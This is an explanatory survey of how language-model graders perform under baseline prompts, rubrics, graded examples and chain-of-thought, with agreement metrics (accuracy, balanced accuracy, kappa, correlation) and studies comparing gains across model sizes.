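# Prompting strategies for language-model graders and how their gains vary with model size

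## How a language model grades and how its grading is checked

A language model can grade text such as a student's answer, a summary or another model's reply. Someone gives the model the text with an instruction to assess it, and the model returns a score or a verdict. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Here, *grader* means the language model together with the prompt that tells it how to assess, because one model can grade quite differently under two prompts. Graders cost little compared with human markers, and many researchers trust them without checking. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as grader explicitly checked it against human judgment.

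The *baseline prompt* is the plainest instruction to grade. People try to improve on it by adding a rubric (written criteria for the grade), few-shot examples (items already graded) or a request for chain-of-thought (reasoning the grader writes before its grade). Many expect these additions to help weaker models more than stronger ones. Whether they do depends partly on how one measures grading quality and what one means by a weak model.

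### What a grader receives and returns

In the simplest setup, the grader receives a question and one answer and returns a number. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a scale of 1 to 10. The prompt specifies a format for the number, such as double square brackets, so that a program can extract it from the reply.

The model assigns a probability to each possible score before it prints one. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses these probabilities to calculate an expected score. If a model gives the score 3 a probability of 0.6 and the score 4 a probability of 0.4, the expected score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The paper uses expected scores because models mostly print whole numbers and often favour one of them, which leaves many answers tied.

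A grader can also choose between two answers to the same question, or declare a tie. Comparing answers side by side may reveal small differences that separate scores would miss. However, ten systems make 45 pairs to compare, and the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. To correct for this, they ran both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice.

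The third format is a yes/no verdict on one criterion. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave graders a trivia question, reference answers and a candidate answer, and let them reply only "correct" or "incorrect".

### One answer under four prompts

Suppose the question is "Why does ice float on water?" and a pupil has written "Because ice is lighter than water." The table shows four ways to ask for a score. In each prompt, the question and the pupil's answer come after the instruction.

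| Prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Grade the answer from 0 to 2. Reply with the number only. |
| With a rubric | The baseline text, plus: 2 = states that ice is less dense than liquid water and that water expands as it freezes. 1 = states only one of these. 0 = states neither. |
| With graded examples | The baseline text, plus: "There is air in ice" gets 0. "Ice doesn't weigh as much" gets 1. "Water expands when it freezes, so a litre of ice weighs less than a litre of water" gets 2. |
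| With a request for reasoning | Grade the answer from 0 to 2. First write two or three sentences on what the answer gets right and what it leaves out. Then give the number on a new line. |

Under the baseline prompt, a 1 and a 2 are both defensible because the prompt doesn't define a full answer. The rubric rules out a 2 because the pupil never mentions expansion, but it doesn't specify whether "lighter" counts as "less dense", so a strict reading gives 0 and a generous one gives 1. The graded examples resolve this ambiguity because one is nearly identical to the pupil's answer, but they provide no principle for grading an answer unlike any of them. The request for reasoning adds no information about the standard, but it lets the model work through the answer before giving a grade. The reasoning must come before the number because a model generates text in order and can use only what is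 already written.

The prompt needs little change for the other two formats. For a choice between two answers, it adds a second answer, such as "Because water expands when it freezes", and the grader picks the better one. For a yes/no verdict, the grader decides whether the answer states that ice is less dense than liquid water.

Published prompts rarely keep these strategies separate. The default single-score prompt of Zheng and colleagues names six qualities to consider, including accuracy and depth, and asks for a short explanation before the rating, so it already combines a brief rubric with chain-of-thought. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's base prompt for rating the sentiment of a sentence contains only an instruction, the meanings of 1, 4 and 7, and an output format. Their longest prompt for judging correctness adds principles, a five-step procedure and 14 worked examples together, so a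 change in the grades cannot be traced to any one of them.

### The human labels

To test a grader, researchers need items that people have graded. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had three experts score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. People disagree, so a grader's agreement with people should be judged against how often people agree with each other. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which answer was better 85% of the time, excluding ties, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, and guessing would give 33%.

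Measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine several people's labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

Agreement among graders is no substitute for human labels, because graders can share a mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that one half of their study has this weakness, because its "true" labels for correct and incorrect answers came partly from the consensus of the graders under test.

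### Measures of agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the grader's label matches the human label. It misleads when one label is rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Grader A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while grader B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.85, but a grader that never flagged anything would score 0.92, because 917 of the responses were harmless.

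*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of passing items that the grader passes and the share of failing items that it fails. Grader A then scores 0.81, grader B 0.75, and the grader that never flags anything 0.50. There is also a mathematical reason to prefer it when the aim is to compare two models' failure rates. If the rates truly differ by Δx, the grader will measure a difference of

Δy = (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × Δx.

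A true gap of ten percentage points shrinks to about six under grader A and about five under grader B. This calculation assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on both models' output, which is not always true. Thakur and colleagues found that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored some models higher than humans did and others much lower.

For numerical scores, the *mean absolute error* is the average distance between the grader's score and the human score. *Bias* is the average of the signed differences, so errors above and below the human score can cancel. In the sentiment test of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, an old word-list program called VADER had a bias of only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, slightly better than the language models' average of 0.07, but its mean absolute error was 1.18 points, compared with 0.37 for the language models.

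A grader can have a small mean absolute error without distinguishing better answers from worse ones. For example, if nearly every answer deserves a 3, a grader that always returns 3 will stay close to the human scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also raises this problem.

*Correlation* measures that ability to tell answers apart. Pearson's r measures how closely a plot of the grader's scores against the human scores fits a straight line, and Spearman's ρ does the same for ranks. Both range from −1 to 1, and neither changes if the grader scores every answer higher or lower by the same amount.

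*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. With P_o for the observed share of agreements and P_e for the share expected if both raters handed out their usual mix of labels at random,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Complete agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a weighted version for ordered scores, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size.

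Humans might score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while a grader scores the same answers 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation (Pearson and Spearman) | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, counting exact matches | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy for pass/fail, pass mark 3 | 75% |

The grader's scores correlate perfectly with the human scores but never match them. Kappa is negative because the observed agreement, P_o, is 0, while chance alone would give 3/16. At a pass mark of 3, the grader passes an answer that should fail. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, guards against this kind of error by computing kappa separately on the pass/fail decision.

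A constant shift in a grader's scores doesn't affect ranking, though it can matter for other uses. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia study, the small model Mistral 7B reached only 66 out of 100 on Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa, but its ranking of nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98.

Kappa can also mislead when most labels are the same. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports a case with 70% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.00. This can happen when one rater passes everything and the other passes 70%, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 70%. Collot and colleagues object more broadly that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true label is known. That seems right for an arithmetic problem with one correct answer, but less so for the quality of an essay, where the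 human label is itself an opinion.

### A test of 54 graders

Han and colleagues tested 54 graders, first by correlation and then by kappa. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The kappa test then compared each remaining grader's agreement with the three experts to the experts' agreement among themselves, which averaged 0.801. A grader passed if it fell no more than one standard deviation below the human average. Twenty-seven passed, including four whose agreement with the humans was unusually high. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was among the nine that failed the kappa test, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

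The study argues from this that correlation alone is insufficient. The four-answer case shows why that argument is logically sound, but the results support it less than they appear to. The nine graders that failed the kappa test had the nine lowest correlations among the 36, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have picked the same 27. The kappa threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since the standard deviation comes from three pairs of humans, and widening the limit to 1.96 standard deviations admits 33 graders.

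### Gain, and what "small" means

The *gain* from a prompting strategy is the grader's score on such a test with the strategy minus its score with the baseline prompt. (For error measures, where lower is better, one subtracts the other way round.) The claim about weaker graders concerns a further subtraction, the *difference in gains*:

difference in gains = gain of the weaker grader − gain of the stronger grader,

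under the same change of prompt. If a weaker grader goes from 60% to 70% accuracy and a stronger one from 85% to 90%, the gains are 10 and 5 points and the difference is 5 points in the weaker grader's favour. The stronger grader has nonetheless shed a third of its errors and the weaker one only a quarter.

The choice of measure can also determine whether a gain appears. In the four-answer case, a rubric that removed the one-point shift would raise accuracy from 0% to 100% but leave the correlation unchanged.

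"Small" is no simpler. It can refer to the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. It can refer to a price tier, which often stands in for size because many companies do not publish parameter counts. Or it can refer to measured strength at grading, which is what the claim needs. In the results of Han and colleagues these come apart:

- Qwen3-4B, with four billion parameters, had a higher kappa than GPT-4o (0.749 against 0.728).
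- OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b edged out its sibling six times the size (0.765 against 0.756, a gap that may be noise).
- Google's budget model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came out slightly above Anthropic's dearer Claude Sonnet 4 (0.777 against 0.768).

Size still tells at the bottom, where a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.005.

Training explains much of the mismatch, since a newer small model may have learned from better data than an older large one, and few developers train models mainly for grading. Prices reflect commercial decisions as well as running costs. Measured strength depends on the test and prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked ten models by agreement with human toxicity ratings under twelve combinations of prompt and scale, and GLM-5.3 came first in four combinations and ninth in two.

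### Early results

The first well-known evidence on prompting and model size points against the claim. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared prompts containing eight worked examples with the reasoning written out to prompts whose examples gave only the answers. Including the reasoning lowered the score of Google's 8-billion-parameter PaLM on school mathematics problems from 4.9% to 4.1%, but raised the 540-billion-parameter version's score from 17.9% to 56.9%. The difference in gains was 39.8 percentage points in favour of the larger model. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported that the method helped only models with at least roughly 100 billion parameters.

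That threshold is approximate, since PaLM with 62 billion parameters had already tripled its score. The models were also solving problems rather than grading. In the study's task most similar to grading, the models judged whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and the smallest PaLM gained more than the largest, 20 points compared with 15. The largest had less room to improve because it started at 80.5%.

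Prompted graders became common the following year. Zheng and colleagues reduced GPT-4's failures on 20 mathematics gradings from 14 to 6 by having it solve the problem first, and to 3 by giving it a reference answer. Liu and colleagues had the model write evaluation steps for each criterion, then added those steps to the prompt. They called this chain-of-thought, but the steps were closer to a rubric, since the grader returned only a score. Adding the steps raised the Spearman correlation between GPT-4's scores for summaries and human ratings from 0.500 to 0.514. Both comparisons used only GPT-4, so they can't show how the gains vary with model size.

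## Rubrics and written criteria

A grader without a rubric applies the standard it learned in training of what makes a good essay or an accurate summary. Written criteria should therefore help most where the intended standard differs from the learned one, and they can do harm if they are wrong.

### Forms of rubric

The shortest rubric names one quality to grade, as in "Score the logicality of this story". The model must then decide what logicality means and what separates a 3 from a 4. A one-sentence definition, such as "how far the story obeys common sense", specifies the meaning, but the model must still decide how to assign the scores.

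Listing traits in the prompt broadens what the model grades. If the prompt names plot, style and originality, a model that would otherwise have graded mostly on style is more likely to assess originality too. It still has to weigh the traits against each other.

Descriptions of the score levels add boundaries between grades. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) used a six-level rubric for school essays in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND. The rubric asks for "outstanding" critical thinking at level 6, "strong" at level 5 and "competent" at level 4. These words rank the levels, but the model must still judge where competent thinking becomes strong.

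A checklist breaks the grade into yes/no questions, for example "Does the report name the storage account that anyone can read?" Whoever writes the list then makes most of the judgements. The grader only has to look for each item, and anything not on the list doesn't affect the grade.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how a rubric changes grading. Graders had to pass or fail reports on 12 artificial cloud-computing systems with planted security problems. Without a rubric, three Claude 5.5 models passed every correct report. But Sonnet 5.5 also passed every report that left out a planted problem, while Haiku 5.5 passed 83% of them and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. The prompt without a rubric did not require reports to be complete. With six hand-written checks per system, Sonnet rejected every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones.

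The format of those checks had little effect on Sonnet's grading. It passed 98% of correct reports when it read the checks as a paragraph, and 96% when it scored each from 1 to 5. What the checks required mattered a great deal. When Opus wrote twelve checks per system, only 4% of the correct reports passed, because many of the checks required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on closing the security hole.

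The hand-written checks had an advantage because their author knew which problems to expect. When the researchers added a real problem the author had not expected, the checks caught none of the 12 reports that omitted it.

### From item verdicts to a grade

The simplest way to combine checks is to give one point for each "yes" and add up the points. Weights can make some items count for more. Adding is lenient, since with equal weights an answer that misses the one essential item out of ten still scores 9.

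The strictest rule passes an answer only if it passes every check. If a correct answer passes check *i* with probability p_i, and the grader's errors are independent, then

P(correct answer passes) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k.

If an answer must pass ten checks, and each wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct answers will pass, even though no single check looks faulty. Allowing one "no" raises the figure to about 91%, but an answer with one serious flaw can then pass too. For one set of model-written checks, Asgari and colleagues raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69% by allowing one "no", without changing the verdict on any check.

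This effect can make a rubric worse than no rubric. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources, Sonnet without a rubric passed 81% of the faithful answers and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks on faithfulness, it passed 41% and caught 95%, so balanced accuracy fell 16 points, from 84% to 68%. Several checks forbade the light inference needed to answer a question from several passages, although the human annotators had accepted it. When the grader read the ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers, presumably because one borderline sentence no longer decided the outcome.

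To find the checks responsible, the study divides each failed answer equally among the checks that failed it. If two checks wrongly fail a correct answer, each gets half the blame. This share equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Here, a check's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders of adding the checks in which that check turns the verdict to "fail". If n checks fail the answer, each comes first among them in 1/n of the orders.

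### Rubrics against generic prompts and text likelihood

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested whether graders follow detailed instructions or mostly apply their own sense of quality. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and none had built-in reasoning. They were tested on 34 criteria from eight datasets with human scores, which included summaries, stories, conversations and worked solutions to reasoning problems.

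Three prompts asked for a score from 1 to 5. The generic prompt asked only about quality, the next added the name of a criterion, and the full rubric added a definition and a description of each score. A fourth condition used no grading prompt at all. It scored a text by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds it:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

A token is a word or part of a word. Low perplexity means the text resembles what the model would have written. The table gives correlations with human scores, and the last column shows the full rubric's correlation minus the generic prompt's.

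| Model | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.068 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.010 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.096 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.050 |
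| Prometheus-2 | 0.333 | – | – | 0.266 | – |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion produced almost all of the gain, and adding the definition and score descriptions raised it by only 0.001. Those details added more than 0.05 for Llama 3 8B and Mistral, the two small general-purpose models. This fits the claim that weaker graders need more instruction. The total gains fit it less well, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-3 both gained less than GPT-4 Turbo. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these averages, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

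Rubric detail helped more where the intended standard was unusual. On a dataset of stories scored for qualities such as logicality, the full rubric raised the average correlation from 0.193 to 0.340. On SummEval, a set of news summaries scored for familiar qualities such as fluency, the full rubric raised it only from 0.345 to 0.376.

Perplexity, which ignores the criteria, correlated with human readability scores at 0.731, compared with 0.341 for the full rubric. For groundedness, or how well a reply uses the facts supplied, its correlations were only 0.007 to 0.108. A grader that prefers familiar-sounding text can therefore appear competent at judging writing quality while ignoring its instructions.

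A rubric also can't give a model an ability it lacks. GPT-4 Turbo's scores for the logical correctness of solutions had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with only 0.34 for Llama 3 70B. The weaker models gave high scores to solutions that people had marked as wrong.

The study reports only Pearson correlations, so it would miss any benefit from correcting a constant shift in a grader's scores.

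### The RAND comparison of five methods

Dev and colleagues asked whether more elaborate use of a rubric beats simply putting it in the prompt. They used four tasks with expert scores:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench: 596 responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 for how far the model complied.
- BioTAQ: 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items.
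- TwistDNA: 70 transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, scored from 0 to 6.

The *single rubric* method puts the whole rubric in one prompt and calls the model once. In *metaprompting*, a model first rewrites the rubric with an expert persona, decision rules and examples. The *list-of-items* method calls the model separately for each required item and adds the results. In *criteria decomposition*, a model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria. A fifth method uses DSPy, a program that searches for prompt wording that reduces error on artificial training examples.

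The table shows each model's error with the single rubric. The figures are mean absolute errors, rescaled so that tasks with different score ranges are comparable, and lower is better.

| Grader | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
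| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.263 | 0.060 |
| Comparison model | 0.286 | 0.346 | – | 0.129 |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | – | 0.187 | – |

The study did not test a prompt without a rubric, so it cannot show how much its single rubric reduced error. Its headline reduction of 9 to 25 percentage points, which it credits to the rubric, is the benefit of using a better model with the same rubric. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error was 25 points lower than that of Prometheus 1, an older 13-billion-parameter model trained for grading. On TwistDNA, its error was 9 points lower than that of GPT-4.1 nano, a cheaper model.

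Criteria decomposition had a higher error than the single rubric for all five models on both tasks where the researchers tried it. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235. DSPy did worse than the single rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Metaprompting sometimes matched the single rubric on essays but did badly on HarmBench, where four of the five models had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. Such similar errors from models of different strength suggest that the rewritten prompt pushed them all towards the same scores.

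These results don't show that detail itself is harmful, because the essay and biology experts had graded with the original rubrics, and any rewriting could move the grader away from their standard. Asgari and colleagues saw such a shift when Opus 5.5 reviewed their hand-written checks. The checks passed 97% of correct reports at first, but after four rounds of review they passed only 6% in one run and 11% in another, mainly because Opus had added demands for advice on repairs. Opus's own first draft of the checks passed 6% of correct reports, and showing Opus 36 reports with the right verdicts raised this to more than 80%.

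The effect of the list-of-items method differed most clearly between models. On BioTAQ it reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155, of GPT-4o mini from 0.175 to 0.148 and of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.152 to 0.136. It increased the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, to 0.144 and 0.146. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. But there were only 48 questions, the confidence intervals overlap, and on TwistDNA the same method made all five models worse.

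The comparison with human graders was a small pilot. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays after a short training, and three research assistants with little background in biology each graded all 48 BioTAQ answers. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was lower than the human graders' error by 3 points on essays and 1.5 points on biology, but only the essay difference was statistically significant. The pilot was too small to reliably detect a 3-point difference. The difference in cost is much more certain, and grading 47 essays costs about $300 with a person and $0.19 with GPT-4.1.

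### RuVerBench

Many rubrics are now used to grade AI agents, whose output can be as long as a book. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests graders on such output. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one criterion with one text, and the grader decides whether the text meets the criterion. In 1,615 items the text is a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens. In the other 843 it is a coding agent's transcript, averaging about 49,000 tokens.

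Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then rechecked every disagreement. A grader's overall score is the average of its balanced accuracies on four types of criterion. Plain accuracy would mislead on the coding transcripts, because a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 83% of the time.

The study tested 18 models that were current in spring 2026, apart from one old one. The table shows a selection.

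| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 70.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

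Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored close to chance on the reports. Without that model, the gap between the strongest and weakest graders is 9 points on reports and 19 on coding transcripts, so the coding transcripts, which are longer, separate the models much better. The human scores are slightly inflated because the final labels came from the same annotators' work.

Peng and colleagues read the graders' mistakes and found two main types. In one, *partial satisfaction*, the grader passes an answer that meets only part of the criterion. For example, one criterion asked for a table row with a study's title, its F-test and its treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

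In *requirement expansion*, the grader adds a condition that isn't in the criterion. For example, one criterion required a report to describe GitHub's filters for code that matches public sources. The report did, but the grader, Claude Opus 4.7, failed it on that criterion because it had not explicitly called the filters a necessary safeguard.

These mistakes depended heavily on the model. Among the top three graders on coding, which came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the average overlap between two models' errors was 16% on reports and 21% on coding, so when one strong grader misjudged a criterion, another often judged it correctly. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding transcripts and too permissive on reports.

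The study also measured how accuracy changes when one call grades several criteria. On reports the changes were small and mixed, from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding transcripts the losses were severe. GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two criteria per call, 19 with three, 23 with four and 35 with five, which would leave it close to guessing. All six models in this test lost accuracy with four or five criteria. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the test used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding items, of which probably only about 30 were failures.

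Other evidence suggests that length is a large part of the problem. When Asgari and colleagues placed the same check in shorter and longer checklists for their brief security reports, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, hardly more than when they ran a grader twice.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did find a loss on chat responses, which are much shorter than coding transcripts. Putting the whole checklist in one call lowered balanced accuracy from 77% to 70% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 82% to 70% for GPT-4.1, so the stronger grader lost more. However, the researchers had selected criteria on which graders disagreed when given the whole checklist at once, which made that method look worse than it would on ordinary criteria.

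### Vague criteria, compound criteria and scattered evidence

RuVerBench measures how graders perform on good criteria. It excludes criteria that are subjective, unverifiable or made up of several independent conditions. Rubrics in everyday use contain all three kinds.

*Vague criteria* use words such as "insightful" or "appropriate" without saying what would count. Other criteria lack a reference point, such as "Uses the most up-to-date information", which has no definite answer unless the rubric fixes a date. Pan and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was right on 95% of criteria about the order of items but on 82% of those about whether a response stayed in its assigned role.

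Rewording a vague criterion can make graders agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five graders the same rubrics, found the clauses on which they disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those clauses without seeing any human labels. On SummEval, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles more than two raters, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A model can make a clause more precise, but without human labels it cannot determine which meaning the rubric's users intended.

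*Compound criteria* bundle several requirements into one item. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists them among common rubric failures because they prevent consistent partial credit. A yes-or-no grade can't show that a report met two of three bundled requirements. Graders also differ in how they treat partial fulfilment. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three graders were stricter than human experts about whether a text met a criterion, probably because they interpreted partial fulfilment differently.

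*ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that graders agreed with people about 20 points less on a three-level scale, with a middle score for partly met criteria, than on yes/no verdicts. Most of that gap may come from the extra label, since random guessing also scores about 17 points lower with three equally common labels than with two. Splitting a criterion into separate checks avoids the middle score but makes the method of combining the verdicts more important.

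*Scattered evidence* is a problem even when the criterion is clear. A grader can confirm that a report mentions a fact by finding one passage, but to confirm that an agent followed a rule throughout, it has to check every place where the rule applied. One RuVerBench criterion required a coding agent to merge similar tests into a single test with varying inputs. GPT-5.4 found some merged tests and passed the transcript, although other tests still repeated each other. In another transcript, the agent broke a rule by editing a file without first reading it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview excused this because the agent had just created the file.

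Ordinary software can check some criteria more reliably than a language model can, and Pan and colleagues suggest using it for rules about format. This approach applies to fewer criteria than one might expect. Han and Kim gave their editor model four simple programs, such as one that detects repeated phrases, to use in place of parts of the rubrics. The editor judged that none of the programs suited any of the 75 sub-criteria.

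## Graded examples in the prompt

A graded example shows a standard applied to one answer and leaves the model to infer the rule. Examples can therefore convey distinctions that are hard to describe in a rubric, but they can also teach the model unintended patterns, such as a preference for one grade.

### What examples convey

Examples show the model what output format to use. This matters most for weak models, which often reply in a form that a program can't read. Zheng and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, as a grader without examples. Between 23% and 79% of its replies had the wrong format, depending on the prompt. Many stated in a sentence which answer was better but left out the marker that the program needed.

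Examples also show what the numbers on a scale mean. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the toxicity of sentences from −3 to 3, the ratings averaged 0.31 points too high after conversion to a seven-point scale, probably because 0 suggests "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. The error shrank with longer prompts, which combined graded sentences with more detailed instructions. For sentiment, where 0 does mean neutral, longer prompts made almost no difference to agreement with people.

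A graded example can also fix the boundary between two grades, as "Ice doesn't weigh as much" did for the pupil's answer about ice.

Finally, examples reflect the preferences of whoever graded them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used average ratings from 10 or 15 people per sentence. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the judgements in their examples, so other models given these examples were imitating GPT-4 rather than a person.

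### Copying the mix of grades

If three of the four examples in a prompt end in "yes", the model may learn that "yes" is the usual answer. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which judged whether an answer to a question about a video matched a reference answer. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four examples. The table shows the share of answers that the grader passed.

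| Examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human labels | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Extra "yes" examples made the grader far too lenient, while extra "no" examples had hardly any effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model was already biased towards "yes", so the "no" examples only offset that bias. Their figures give little support for this, since with balanced examples the grader passed about as many answers as people did. They also did not record the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which would have shown a bias directly. The result comes from a single set of examples with extra "yes" labels, which also had a different mix of question types.

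With balanced labels (two examples of each kind), the grader still disagreed with the human labels on 30% to 41% of the answers.

A model can also base its grades on a surface feature that happens to correlate with the grades in the examples. In the ice prompt, the example with full marks is the longest of the three, so a model could give higher marks to longer answers.

### Choosing the examples

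Clear cases have the most reliable labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose sentences on which people agreed and whose average rating was close to a point on the scale. No sentence averaged 7, the maximum, so they counted averages of 6.7 or more as 7. Borderline cases show more clearly where one grade ends and the next begins, but people disagree about them more, so a borderline example may reflect one person's opinion.

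Another method is to search for examples that resemble the item being graded. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), which had models predict how human annotators would label a text, found this the most effective of the selection methods it tested. Choosing examples by how much the annotators had disagreed about them gave inconsistent results.

The order of the examples also matters. Ahmad and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2022) in which reordering the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30 points, although those models were classifying text rather than grading answers.

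An example can include the reason for its grade or only the grade. Reasons show which feature of the answer mattered, but they lengthen the prompt. Leaving them out may harm models trained to reason before they answer. In *MedUPS* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, five examples with answers but no reasoning lowered performance, probably because the models copied the short form and reasoned less. The loss was largest for the models that otherwise reasoned most, which supports this explanation.

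Luck plays a large part in the choice of examples. Ahmad and colleagues also tested five prompts, each with a different single example. On the full NExT-QA test, the grader passed between 53% and 71% of answers, depending on the example. The first example raised the share passed by 16 points over the prompt without examples, but the average rise across all five was 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The model that wrote the answers saw the same examples, so some of this variation comes from the answers themselves. They recommend testing at least four sets of examples and reporting the average.

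### Two tests from 2023

Zheng and colleagues added three examples to their prompt for choosing between two answers: a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie. In their test with swapped answers, consistency rose from 65% to 78% for GPT-4, from 46% to 55% for GPT-3.5 and from 24% to 64% for Claude-v1.

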